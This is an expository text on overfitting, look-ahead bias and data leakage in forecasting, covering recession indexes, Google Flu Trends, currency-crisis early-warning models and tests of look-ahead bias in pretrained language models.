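Stock and Watson searched again, this time knowing about the 1990 recession. They drew up two lists of 15 series and tried all 16,383 possible indexes of up to seven series from each. One list left out interest rates and exchange rates and included some series that had done well in 1990, such as consumer expectations. When they rebuilt their model with the best index from that list, it gave recession probabilities of 84 to 92 percent from July to October 1990. But it would have given almost no advance warning of the 1969 and 1974 recessions, and only ambiguous signals in 1979 and 1981.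 They acknowledged that they had chosen the series with hindsight and that choosing them beforehand was an unsolved problem.

The useful indicators changed again in the next recession, in 2001. According to *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform During the 2001 Recession?* (2003), housing starts and consumer sentiment gave no early warning. The spread between long and short interest rates, which had failed in 1990, did point to slower growth, though no indicator predicted how sharp the slowdown would be. The NBER stopped publishing the Stock and Watson indexes after the December 2003 release. Its announcement, *Stock-Watson Experimental Coincident, Leading and Recession Indexes*, mentions progress on newer methods and does not describe the project as a failure.

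An index chosen through a large search can still perform well in a later recession. An older index of leading indicators also came from NBER researchers' search through hundreds of series, and the economist Geoffrey Moore had at one stage cut the list to eight. Filardo (2004), in *The 2001 US recession*, found that models using this index did particularly well in 2001, even on the data available at the time. He wrote the paper for a book in Moore's honour, but he had already evaluated the same models in 1999, so he did not choose them to fit the new recession. Government statisticians had also revised the index's components several times, which gave it more chances to improve. Stock and Watson remarked in 1989 that such revisions might reflect real changes in the economy or might correct earlier overfitting.

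### Google Flu Trends

Google tested far more indicators to build Google Flu Trends, a service launched in 2008 to estimate how much flu there was in the United States one or two weeks before the official figures came out. Engineers compared weekly counts of each of the 50 million most common searches with the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. They had 128 weeks of data for each of nine regions, or 1,152 data points.

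The engineers behind Google Flu Trends tested each of 50 million search terms separately in every region, which meant fitting 450 million models, and ranked the terms by how well they matched flu data. The final version used the top 45. Searches about high school basketball ranked in the top 100 because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. The engineers left them out, but terms that look more relevant can also follow the calendar instead of the disease. With so many candidates, many terms that peak in winter will match flu closely by chance.

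The 1,152 points also contained much less independent information than their number suggests, because they covered four winters and flu tends to rise and fall in all nine regions at about the same time of year. A held-out test on 42 further weeks gave an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures, but those weeks contained only one more ordinary winter, so the test could not distinguish a term that tracked flu from one that tracked the season.

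In 2009, a new strain of flu spread in the United States outside the usual season, and Google's flu-tracking service missed it. Google revised the model that September, but the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In the 2012–13 season, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the official figure. A simple projection from official figures that were already two weeks old was more accurate, with an average error of 0.31 percentage points against 0.49 for Google's model.

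Overfitting was probably not the only cause. Google kept changing its search engine, and when it began suggesting related searches and possible diagnoses, people may have searched for flu treatments more often without being any sicker. Heavy news coverage may have had a similar effect. The search data was still useful, since combining Google's estimates with the older official figures cut the average error to 0.23.

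### Correcting for the number of trials

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, multiplies the probability of a chance result by the number of trials. A random indicator that gives a signal 20 percent of the time has a probability of 0.0067 of signaling at least four of five crises. Multiplied by 200 trials, this exceeds 1, so the result is no evidence. Even a perfect record of five out of five has a corrected probability of 0.00032 × 200, or 6.4 percent, which misses the usual 5 percent standard. No indicator with this signal rate can therefore pass when there are five crises and 200 candidates. The correction is too harsh when the trials overlap, as ten versions of the same indicator do.

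Halbert White's Reality Check, published in 2000, allows for the overlap. The researcher chooses a benchmark, such as always forecasting the base rate, and records how much each specification gained on it in each period. The researcher then builds thousands of artificial histories by drawing blocks of past periods at random, and subtracts each specification's actual average gain from its average gain in each history, so that none has a real advantage. The best remaining gain in each history shows how well the winner of a search could do by luck. If the actual winner's average gain is larger than this best gain in at least 95 percent of the histories, luck is an unlikely explanation.

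Researchers who study trading strategies use another measure, the probability of backtest overfitting. They divide the past into, say, 16 blocks, which gives 12,870 ways to choose eight of them. For each choice, they find the specification that did best on those eight blocks and rank it against the others on the remaining eight. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of choices for which that specification ranks in the bottom half. If it is close to 50 percent, doing best in the search does not help predict later performance.

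Neither method adds crises to the record. With only five, many of the halves will contain one or two, and the artificial histories will repeat the same few episodes. The methods also don't protect against a new kind of crisis. Stock and Watson's experiments suggested that the search had inflated their R² by about 0.1, but the simulated economy in those experiments never changed, and their forecasts worsened by far more than that in the 1990 recession.

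All of these corrections also need an accurate count of what the researcher tried. Suppose someone tests 200 random indicators, finds one with a perfect record on five crises, and remembers only the 20 that seemed serious. The corrected probability then comes out at 0.6 percent instead of 6.4 percent, which makes the result look more convincing than it should. The Reality Check and the probability of backtest overfitting also need the full record of every discarded specification, because they compare the selected specification with the rejected ones.

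Even a careful researcher may not be able to supply that record, because other people have already searched the same history. NBER researchers drew up their first list of leading indicators in the 1930s, starting with 487 series. By 1989 government statisticians had revised the official index more than once, using many of the same recessions that Stock and Watson then used to fit their own. An economist who tests a single indicator because earlier studies found it useful may be relying on the result of hundreds of earlier trials.

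## Three currency-crisis models tested on the 1997 Asian crises

By the time Thailand devalued the baht in July 1997, three teams of economists had proposed statistical models of currency crises. Berg and Pattillo, two economists at the IMF, tested how well an analyst who had those models in late 1996 could have predicted the Asian crises of 1997. The models were the signals approach of Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, the probit regression of Frankel and Rose, and a model that Sachs, Tornell and Velasco had built to explain which countries suffered most after Mexico devalued in December 1994.

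Berg and Pattillo picked these models partly because the models had done well in-sample. They kept the designers' indicators and formulas, corrected a few calculation mistakes, re-estimated the thresholds and weights on data up to the end of 1996, and made forecasts for 1997. However, they used later, revised figures instead of those available to an analyst in 1996.

Some economists doubted that 1997 was a fair test. One group blamed the Asian crises on weak bank supervision, poor corporate governance and corruption, which none of the models measured. Another saw them as panics, whose timing is nearly impossible to predict. Berg and Pattillo replied that every set of crises has something new about it, and that Thailand in 1997 looked a lot like Mexico in 1994, with an overvalued currency and a boom in bank lending for property. A model also has to work on crises with new features to be of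 much use to officials.

### Comparing forecasts of different things

The three models did not forecast the same event. The signals approach gives the probability of a crisis within 24 months, Frankel and Rose's regression gives the probability of a large depreciation within a calendar year, and the third model estimates how severe an attack will be. To compare them, Berg and Pattillo ranked countries by predicted risk, ranked them again by what happened to them in 1997, and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists:

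ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of countries and d is the difference between a country's two ranks. Identical lists give 1, unrelated lists give about 0, and exactly reversed lists give −1.

| Model | Countries ranked | Correlation with 1997, original version | Correlation with 1997, modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart | 23 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Frankel and Rose | 13 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
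| Sachs, Tornell and Velasco | 23 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

The modified versions include changes that Berg and Pattillo tried themselves. A useless forecast has about a one in 20 chance of reaching a correlation of 0.35 or more with 23 countries, or about 0.48 or more with 13. Only the signals approach did better than that.

### The signals approach in 1997

For this model, Berg and Pattillo dropped the five European countries in the original sample and added eight emerging economies, including Korea. They set the thresholds on data up to April 1995, because an analyst just before the Thai crisis could not know which later months would precede a crisis. They calculated a crisis probability for each country in each month from May 1995 to December 1996, and counted a probability above 25 percent as an alarm.

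| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 | 52 |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 |

Of the 83 alarms, 52 were false. The model gave an alarm in only 25 percent of the pre-crisis months. A crisis followed 37 percent of alarms and 24 percent of the months without an alarm, so an alarm carried some information but not much. A stricter threshold of 50 percent produced only six alarms. Five were correct, but they covered just 4 percent of the pre-crisis months.

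The model was worse at telling pre-crisis months from calm ones in the new period than in-sample, although 63 percent of its alarms had been false in-sample too. It gave alarms in 15 percent of calm months in both periods, but the share of pre-crisis months with an alarm fell from 41 to 25 percent, which raised the noise-to-signal ratio from 0.37 to 0.61. The share of correct alarms did not fall only because crises were more common in the new period, when 27 percent of months came before one, compared with 18 percent in-sample. At the in-sample base rate, about 26 percent of alarms in the new period would have been correct instead of 37 percent.

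Berg and Pattillo calculated that a useless model would have a 1.4 percent chance of doing this well, but they counted all 460 country-months as separate observations. No country could contribute more than 20 months, so the 122 pre-crisis months may have come from as few as seven countries, and most of those crises belonged to the same wave. The rank correlation is better evidence because it uses each country once, although it still treats neighbours in the same panic as independent.

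The rankings for individual countries are less impressive than the correlation of 0.54. Thailand had the worst crisis of the 23 countries and Indonesia the third worst, but the model ranked them 16th and 18th by average predicted risk during 1996. Thailand's predicted probability of a crisis stayed below 17 percent all year. Korea's was above 30 percent, but only in the first half of the year. The model did better at the low-risk end of the list. India, Bolivia, Uruguay and Israel shared the lowest predicted risk, and all four were among the nine least affected countries.

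The model ranked the Philippines and Brazil highest. Berg and Pattillo classed both as countries without a crisis, because neither met the three-standard-deviation rule in 1997. But *International Financial Crises* (2003), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists both among 14 major financial crises between 1990 and 2001. The Philippines was part of the Asian wave, and Brazil's crisis came in 1998. So some of the 52 false alarms may have been false only under Berg and Pattillo's definition of a crisis.

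Two of the changes that Berg and Pattillo tried improved the forecasts. They added the current account (roughly, exports minus imports) as a share of national income, and the level of broad money relative to reserves, where the original model had used only its growth. Thailand rose from 16th to seventh and Indonesia from 18th to 11th, and the model gave alarms in 32 percent of pre-crisis months. Economists had discussed both variables before 1997, so an analyst could have included them then. But Berg and Pattillo already knew the outcome when they chose them, and they acknowledge that this departs from a pure out-of-sample test. The original version was not entirely free of hindsight either, because Kaminsky described the weighted composite in 1998. The weights follow fairly directly from the earlier results, so this probably mattered little.

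Edison ran a similar test with 28 countries and seven more indicators. Her model showed signs of vulnerability in the Asian economies months before July 1997, but it also often missed crises or predicted ones that never came. One of her new indicators, the yearly change in short-term foreign debt relative to reserves, gave at least one signal before 11 of 12 crises, the best detection rate of any indicator. Its data started only in 1986 and covered nine of the 28 countries. None of the three models from before 1997 had used short-term debt relative to reserves, and most interest in it came after the Asian crises, when economists were looking for what they had missed.

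### The criticism of percentile thresholds

Jason Furman and Joseph Stiglitz also applied the signals approach to Asia in 1998 and judged it less favorably. They found some successes and many false alarms, and argued that even the successes came from how the method sets thresholds. Each country's threshold depends on its own history, so a small change can count as extreme in a country that has been stable, as the Asian countries had been for years. On this view, the model would have given warnings about them whether or not they were in danger.

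The thresholds vary widely across countries. In Edison's version, the threshold for reserves was a fall of about 9 percent in Thailand, 22 percent in Korea and 50 percent in Mexico.

Berg and Pattillo answered that a change that is unusual for a particular country may be what matters. They used the analogy, for which they thank Stiglitz, of a doctor who may ask whether a patient has lost weight rather than how the patient compares with a standard chart. They also found that, in-sample, the model did not systematically give too many warnings for calm countries. The 1997 rankings support this finding. If the method had overstated risk in stable Asian economies, Thailand and Indonesia should have ranked near the top in 1996, but they ranked near the bottom. Furman and Stiglitz's explanation therefore doesn't fit the two countries where it should have fitted best, though this does not show that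 percentiles are the best choice.

### Two models that did no better than guessing

Frankel and Rose's model was hard to test because it uses annual data. The Asian devaluations came late in the year, so no country's average exchange rate fell far enough in 1997 to meet the model's definition of a crisis. Berg and Pattillo therefore could not count correct and false alarms, and instead compared predicted risk with actual depreciation in the 13 countries that had the necessary data. The correlation was 0.33, which could easily be due to chance with so few countries.

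They then searched through other measures of reserves, debt and trade to improve the model, and added reserves relative to broad money and the share of trade in the economy. On past data, the new version gave a probability above 25 percent before 63 percent of crashes, up from 43 percent, and its pseudo-R² (a measure of fit for probit models) rose from 0.20 to 0.32. The correlation with 1997 fell to 0.12. Neither correlation can be distinguished from zero, so the fall itself means little, but the better in-sample fit brought no improvement on the new crises.

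Sachs, Tornell and Velasco had a more specific theory. After Mexico devalued, investors pulled money out of many emerging markets, but the damage was severe only where a currency was already weak. In their account, investors expect a devaluation when a country has an overvalued currency or shaky banks, few reserves to pay out, and an economy too fragile to stand higher interest rates. They then flee and bring the devaluation about. The equation for country i is:

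INDᵢ = β₁ + β₂RERᵢ + β₃LBᵢ + β₄RERᵢ·DLRᵢ + β₅LBᵢ·DLRᵢ + β₆RERᵢ·DWFᵢ + β₇LBᵢ·DWFᵢ + εᵢ

IND is the severity of the attack from November 1994 to April 1995, combining depreciation with lost reserves. RER is the real depreciation of the currency between the late 1980s and the early 1990s, so a low value suggests overvaluation. LB is the size of the lending boom, used as a proxy for weak banks. DLR equals 1 if a country has low reserves, DWF equals 1 if it has weak fundamentals, and each is 0 otherwise. ε is the error term. The theory implies that a lending boom does not make an attack more severe in a country with ample reserves and strong fundamentals, so β₃ should be zero. In a country with low reserves and weak fundamentals, the effect is β₃ + β₅ + β₇, which should be positive.

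The equation had six explanatory terms and an R² of 0.69 for the 20 countries. But six columns of random numbers would give an average R² of about 6/19, or 0.32, in a sample that size. The "low reserves" group was the bottom quarter of the sample, so two of the coefficients depended on about five countries.

When Berg and Pattillo added three countries and used revised data, the R² fell to 0.44, or 0.22 when adjusted for the number of terms. They then moved every date forward two years and applied the 1995 coefficients to 1997. The forecasts accounted for 1 percent of the variation in the actual rankings, or 5 percent in the best variant they tried. Even when they re-estimated the equation on the 1997 crises themselves, it did somewhat worse than the signals approach, which had not used any 1997 data.

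Sachs and his co-authors wanted to explain the 1995 crises, not to build a warning system. But if their explanation had identified what makes countries vulnerable in general, it should have worked at least roughly for the 1997 crises.

### Tornell's repaired model

In 1998 Tornell published a version of the model that did seem to predict the Asian crises. The equation fitted the combined data from 1994–95 and 1997 well, and its coefficients were about the same in both episodes. He also estimated it on the 1994–95 crises alone and used it to forecast 1997. The forecasts were much better than those of the original model and about as good as those of the signals approach.

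This test was out-of-sample by the usual definition, because no 1997 data went into the coefficients. But Tornell chose the form of the equation after the Asian crises, so the 1997 data still influenced the model. The equation differed from the 1996 version in several apparently small ways, and Berg and Pattillo concluded that those changes made the difference between failure and success.

A researcher can do this without meaning to. Suppose an economist tries 20 versions of a model on the same 23 held-back countries and keeps the best. Even if every version is useless and independent of the others, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one reaches a correlation of 0.35. The economist can then truthfully report that the held-back data were never used to estimate that version's coefficients.

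Matthieu Bussière and Christian Mulder tested Tornell's model on the crises of 1998, when Russia defaulted and investors again left emerging markets. Those crises could not have influenced the model in this way, and Berg and Pattillo report that it performed poorly on them.

*External Vulnerability in Emerging Market Economies* (Mulder and Bussière, 1999), the published version of that work, gives more favorable results for a different model. Its abstract reports that the variables in an IMF staff model predicted the 1998 crisis well out-of-sample. IMF staff were still refining their model in 1999 and 2000, so this may be a less demanding test than the one Tornell's model failed.

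### Models in regular use since 1999

The IMF began regularly tracking several models in 1999, which gave it forecasts dated before the events. One model was a version of the signals approach, and another, built inside the IMF, was a probit regression with five variables: overvaluation of the currency, the current account, reserve losses, export growth, and short-term debt relative to reserves. The last variable reflects what economists learned from the Asian crises, so only later crises can test this model.

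Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2005), in *Assessing Early Warning Systems*, called the results mixed. One of the two models that looked one or two years ahead did better than guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on the other was inconclusive. Two private-sector models with shorter horizons generally did poorly.

The GAO auditors quantified the IMF's own assessments. About 80 percent of the alarms were false, and a crisis followed in about 9 percent of the cases without an alarm. A crisis was therefore roughly twice as likely after an alarm (about 20 percent) as without one. The models did reasonably well on Turkey's 2001 crisis but missed Argentina's in 2002.

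The difference between a false-alarm rate of 80 percent and the 63 percent in Berg and Pattillo's test may come mostly from the base rate, the share of months that came before a crisis. With the same noise-to-signal ratio of 0.61, 80 percent of alarms would be false if that share were 13 percent instead of 27 percent. Eduardo Borensztein remarked at the IMF's 2001 forum that the previous two years had been calmer than average. The comparison is rough, because the IMF used lower probability thresholds, 15 percent for the signals approach and 23 percent for its own model.

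Deutsche Bank's model, the Alarm Clock, shows how hard it is to forecast currency crises over a short horizon. From January 2000 the bank used it to forecast, one month ahead, whether any of about 19 emerging-market currencies would fall by 10 percent or more. Over about 20 months it predicted 48 such falls, and six occurred, so at least 42 of the predictions were wrong. Peter Garber, who presented the results at the IMF forum, still thought the performance reasonably good, because a trading strategy that followed the model had earned about as much as it did in-sample. False alarms are worse for officials, who may raise interest rates and slow the economy to prevent a crisis that was not coming, than for investors, who can still profit if the currency slips a little.

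At the same forum, Kristin Forbes of the US Treasury compared the Alarm Clock with models from Goldman Sachs and Credit Suisse First Boston, using the 16 countries that all three covered. The three models did not all agree on the most vulnerable country in any month from January to October 2001. In May, every pair of models gave negatively correlated scores. She found this hard to understand, since the models used many of the same variables to predict similar things. Carmen Reinhart, who chaired the forum, was less surprised, because the designers had built their models for different purposes.

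How useful the models were depends on the alternatives, which were poor in 1997. The rating agencies' first warning about any of the main Asian crisis countries was a negative outlook that Moody's gave Thailand in February 1997, and Berg and Pattillo note that the agencies did not downgrade the others until the middle of the year or later. They also found little evidence that interest rates or currency traders' expectations predict crises. The IMF judged in 1998 that the models were not much better than informed guesses, but added that the crises had surprised the whole credit rating industry. The IMF's own economists had done no better. Before the 14 crises on the GAO list, they had forecast average growth of 4.4 percent, but output shrank by an average of 5.7 percent.

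The GAO figures do not describe the IMF's whole system. The IMF objected that the auditors had given too much importance to the models, which were one of six sources it used to judge a country's vulnerability. The others included market prices and the views of its country specialists.

### The old indicators in 2008 and 2009

The global financial crisis provided another test, more than ten years after Kaminsky and her colleagues chose their indicators. In September 2008 the Colombian peso lost 13 percent of its value against the dollar, and in November the Korean won lost about as much. In January 2009 Venezuela's reserves fell by almost 40 percent.

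Arduini, De Arcangelis and Del Bello (2011), in *Currency Crises During the Great Recession*, extended the original dataset to January 2010 and added 17 countries to the original 20. They also tried several ways of turning the composite into a probability, in case the original method was at fault. The indicators still failed to forecast the currency crises of the Great Recession and did significantly worse than they had in Asia. Those crises hit countries with rapid growth and cautious policies as well as weaker ones.

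Arduini and colleagues then built a shorter composite from four mainly financial indicators: domestic credit, the real exchange rate, reserves, and the gap between domestic and foreign interest rates. They expected it to do at least as well as the original, since the currency crises of the previous two decades had been largely financial. It performed about the same as the original, and it too did worse in 2007–09 than in the Asian crisis, even though they had designed it with hindsight after the 2007–09 crisis.

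IMF staff still used the signals approach in *A Model to Assess the Probabilities of Growth, Fiscal, and Financial Crises* (Basu, Chamon and Crowe, 2017), with separate models for each type of crisis and for advanced and emerging economies. Newer methods may do better. Hellwig (2021) tested models of fiscal crises, in which governments struggle to pay their debts, and found that machine-learning methods could beat a simple rule of thumb out of sample, while standard regressions could not. But all the crises in that comparison had happened before Hellwig chose the methods, just as the Asian crises had happened before Tornell revised his equation.

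## Using information from after the forecast date

Tornell's test of his revised equation suffers from look-ahead bias, which occurs when information that did not exist at the forecast date inflates a test result. Look-ahead bias is easy to confuse with overfitting because both make a model look better than it is, but a model can have either one without the other.

Suppose that in 1996 an economist fits twelve indicators to ten past crises and publishes the formula. If the formula does badly over the next five years because it had matched accidents of the old crises, it was overfitted, but the test was fair and revealed the problem. Another economist issues a warning whenever a country's credit grows faster than its average for 1970 to 1995. This rule has no weights and nobody searched for it, so there is almost nothing to overfit. But nobody could have known that average before the end of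 1995, so testing the rule on earlier years uses information that forecasters didn't have at the time.

Adding crises to the sample reduces overfitting, and testing on held-back data reveals it. Neither helps against look-ahead bias, which can also affect the held-back data. A larger sample makes the estimates more precise but does not remove this bias.

### How later information gets into a test

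Setting a threshold with data from the whole period can create signals that nobody would have received at the time. Suppose a country's credit grew by 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 13, 14 and 12 percent in the ten years before a crisis, and an indicator gives a signal when growth is in the top fifth of the country's years. For an analyst in the tenth year, 12 percent is the third-highest of ten figures, so there is no signal. The crisis then slows lending, and growth stays below 8 percent for the next ten years. If an analyst later sets the threshold using all twenty years, the top fifth is the four years with growth of 14, 13, 12 and 11 percent, so the year before the crisis counts as a signal. It does so only because growth was low after the crisis. Fitting a trend line through the whole period, or using figures that statisticians revised afterwards, also brings in information that was not available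 at the time.

Crisis windows cause a less obvious problem, because an analyst cannot sort a month into the four-cell table until its window has closed. With a 24-month window, January 1996 counts as a pre-crisis month if a crisis starts by January 1998, which a forecaster in April 1997 cannot know. Berg and Pattillo therefore ended their data at April 1995, the last month whose window had closed. An economist who builds the same model in 1999 and trains it on data up to April 1997 would label the 22 months of Thai data from July 1995 on as pre-crisis because of the July 1997 crisis, which the model is supposed to predict.

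A forecaster who labels all the recent months as calm because no crisis has come yet teaches the model that Thailand's condition in 1996 was safe. Keeping only the recent months whose outcome is known doesn't work either, because those are all months that a crisis has already followed. The sample gains pre-crisis months but no calm ones, and the base rate comes out too high. The forecaster has to drop the last 24 months entirely, even though they are the most up-to-date evidence.

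Random splits leak information between neighbouring months. In cross-validation, a common way to test a model, the researcher randomly divides the data into, for example, five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. With 80 percent of months in training, a test month has a 96 percent chance of being next to at least one training month. Thailand's population in August 1996 was between the figures for July and September, and both of those months are also labelled as pre-crisis. A method that copies the label of the most similar training month will therefore "predict" the Thai crisis from population alone, even though population has no bearing on crises. Holding back all of Thailand's data helps only partly if Indonesia and Korea in 1997 stay in the training data, since the same wave of crises hit all three.

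Holopainen and Sarlin (2015), in *Toward robust early-warning models*, tested banking-crisis models on 15 crises in 15 European Union countries, using both cross-validation and a stricter test that trained each model only on earlier quarters. They added the stricter test because random sampling may give cross-validation an advantage when the data depend on time. Newer machine-learning methods, such as neural networks, beat the conventional ones in both tests. The stricter test needs a longer record, which is a drawback with only 15 crises.

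A researcher who uses only data available at the forecast date can still use hindsight in choosing the variable. Short-term foreign debt relative to reserves, for example, owes much of its fame to economists who explained the Asian crises as bank runs. Suppose that 30 useless, independent ratios were available in 1996 and that each had a 5 percent chance of seeming to pick out the countries hit in 1997. There is a 79 percent chance that at least one would do so, and economists writing in 1998 would have focused on it. Short-term debt also has a good rationale, because a country that owes more within a year than it holds in reserves is in trouble if lenders stop renewing their loans. It may well be a useful indicator, but the Asian crises can't be used to test it because they helped bring it to economists' attention.

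### Leakage in civil-war prediction

Researchers in machine learning call this kind of error leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between the predictors and the outcome that comes from the way researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They list eight types of leakage, including preparing training and test data together, using predictors that stand in for the outcome, and training on data from after the test period. They gathered 22 reviews from 17 fields, which had found leakage in 294 papers. The true number is probably higher, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

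Kapoor and Narayanan looked closely at research on predicting civil wars. Twelve papers had tested their models on held-back data and shared their complete code and data. Four of these claimed that complex machine-learning models were much better than logistic regression, and all four had leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan found no leakage in the other eight.

In the earliest of the four, from 2016, David Muchlinski and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, the preprint of the same study, explain that more than 95 percent of the values in the test data were missing, and that 70 of the 90 variables had no values there at all. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps using the training and test data together, and the procedure could draw on the column that recorded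 whether a war had begun, so the filled-in values contained information about the outcome. In the original data, the values for agricultural exports as a share of the economy overlapped a great deal between war and peace, but the filled-in values did not overlap at all.

Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) reused a dataset whose missing values Muchlinski's team had already filled in. The table shows the results in AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen case of war than to a randomly chosen case of peace. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

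| Study | Best complex model, reported | Best complex model, corrected | Best logistic regression, reported | Best logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Wang's was the only case where a complex model kept any lead, and that lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. When Kapoor and Narayanan tested on the years after 1988 instead of using a random split, the lead disappeared, and logistic regression scored 0.80 against the complex model's 0.77.

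The fourth paper, by Kaufman and colleagues (2019), had a different flaw. Its predictors included the number of civil wars already in progress and the estimated length of the war, which is blank when there is no war. The best model's reported accuracy was 99.0 percent. Without those variables, its accuracy was about 97.5 percent, the same as that of a rule that predicts whatever happened the year before.

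Leakage also helped the logistic regressions, but usually less. In a logistic regression, estimated risk can only keep rising or keep falling as a variable increases, whereas a random forest can learn that the peaceful cases all fall within one narrow range of values, and careless filling of missing data had created such ranges. Kapoor and Narayanan showed the effect with simulated data that had one useful variable and a best possible accuracy of about 69 percent. Measured accuracy rose as they deleted more of the values and refilled them with the faulty method.

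The corrected figures are poor estimates of what the models can do because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, a test set missing 95 percent of its values is poor evidence either way. The figures also don't show that complex models never outperform simpler ones, and Holopainen and Sarlin's results suggest that they sometimes do. But none of the four errors was visible in the text of the papers, and Kapoor and Narayanan found them only by going through the code and data.

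### Pretrained models

In all these cases, a careful researcher could remove the leaked information and run the test again. That is not possible with an ordinary large language model, which learns to predict the next word from an enormous collection of text. If an economist gives such a model Thailand's figures for 1996 and asks how likely a crisis is, every figure may predate the crisis, but the model's training text contains many accounts of July 1997. What the model learned from them is spread across billions of internal numbers, and nobody knows how to delete it reliably.

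Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, give a precise definition. They write the outcome as

outcome = μ(X) + ε

where μ(X) is the best possible forecast from the information X available at the time, and ε is the part that nobody could have forecast. A forecast has look-ahead bias if it is correlated with ε. To detect the bias, a researcher can therefore check whether a model succeeds at something unpredictable.

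Sarkar and Vafa gave a language model transcripts of companies' earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it to list the risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist yet, appeared in 6.8 percent of the answers. They also asked the model to name the winners of US House elections decided by margins of 0.5 to 2 percent, using only the candidates' biographies. It was right 70 to 80 percent of the time. Such tests can show that a model uses later information but cannot rule it out, because the model may use that information without mentioning it.

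*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) introduced a way to measure lookahead bias in each forecast. The researcher asks the model whether a company's share price rose or fell on a given date without providing any news or financial data, so a confident answer must come from the training text. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, a slide presentation of this work, gives the example of Kodak on July 29, 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. According to *Discussion*, a commentator's slides from May 2026, forecasts based on news headlines were more accurate where this confidence was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence strengthened the link between forecast and actual return by about 32 percent. The effect was not significant for dates after the end of the training data, as one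 would expect if recall was the cause.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The easiest remedy is to instruct a language model to ignore everything after the forecast date. Sarkar and Vafa found that this did not stop the model from using later information. Hiding the companies' names didn't either, because the model could identify 70 percent of them from the rest of the text.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, ran a larger test with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and others after the latest. Li and colleagues told the models to use only what was known before January 1, 2023. They graded the forecasts by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. If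 the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets of questions, but it closed only 48 percent of the gap between them.

The older questions were about as hard as the newer ones for human forecasters on the site, who scored 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which was before the end of one model's training data and after the end of the other's. The model with the later training data scored 0.136 and the other 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions that were new to both.

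The instruction closed 91 percent of the gap for business questions but only 33 percent for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that models retain more about heavily reported events. Financial crises are also heavily reported, so in a test of crisis forecasts the share closed would probably be nearer 33 percent.

Inspecting a model's written reasoning does not solve the problem. The reasoning of models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned later events, and Li and colleagues classed 98.8 percent of it as clean. But the remaining gap was larger for these models (0.097) than for the others (0.067).

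*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) presents a check for macroeconomic forecasts that doesn't require knowing the outcome. One prompt gives the date as May 15, 2005, supplies the current interest rate, growth and inflation, tells the model to use nothing it knows from after May 2002, and asks for the US central bank's interest rate a year later. A second prompt is identical except that the date is far in the future. A model that followed the instruction would give the same spread of forecasts for both prompts, and none of the models passed. One answer to the 2005 prompt used only the 1990s in its reasoning and forecast 5.0 percent, which turned out to be correct. This could be luck, since steady quarter-point rises also lead to that rate. A failed test shows that a model's forecasts depend on a date that should not matter, but not how much accuracy the model gained from leaked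 information.

Better prompt wording helps somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models first restate the cutoff date and then recall relevant facts from before it. On questions that did not mention the later event but whose answers it had caused, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 51 to 66 percent. The usual advice to let a model think step by step lowered it to 25 percent, perhaps because the model brought up later events as it reasoned. Even with the best prompt, a third of the answers failed. Warning indicators involve this kind of question, since an analyst who asks about credit and reserves in 1996 does not mention a crisis.

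### Models trained up to a date

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing a model only on events after its training ended, but published cutoff dates are not a safe guide to when that was. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the stated date, and the strict limit is its release date, provided the developer has not since added newer information to the model's standing instructions. This leaves very little to test on for crises, because very few currency crises, if any, will have occurred since the release of a model that came out this year.

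The alternative is to train models from scratch on old text. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each on about 100 billion words and word fragments. The usual examples for teaching models to follow instructions come from people or models with modern knowledge, so the team made examples using only words from documents of the right year, plus simple connecting words.

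They then had the models label about 61,000 news headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good or bad for a company's share price, and measured how well the labels predicted the next day's return. When each year's headlines went to the model trained through the previous year, a rise of one standard deviation in the signal was associated with an extra return of 0.283 percentage points. When the 2024 model labelled all the headlines, the figure was 0.330, about a sixth higher. The part of the 2024 model's signal that differed from the signal of the models trained through the previous year also predicted returns, a result that would be very unlikely by chance. Yan and colleagues tested two other families of dated models and found the same inflation in one but not in the other, whose forecasts were weak to begin with.

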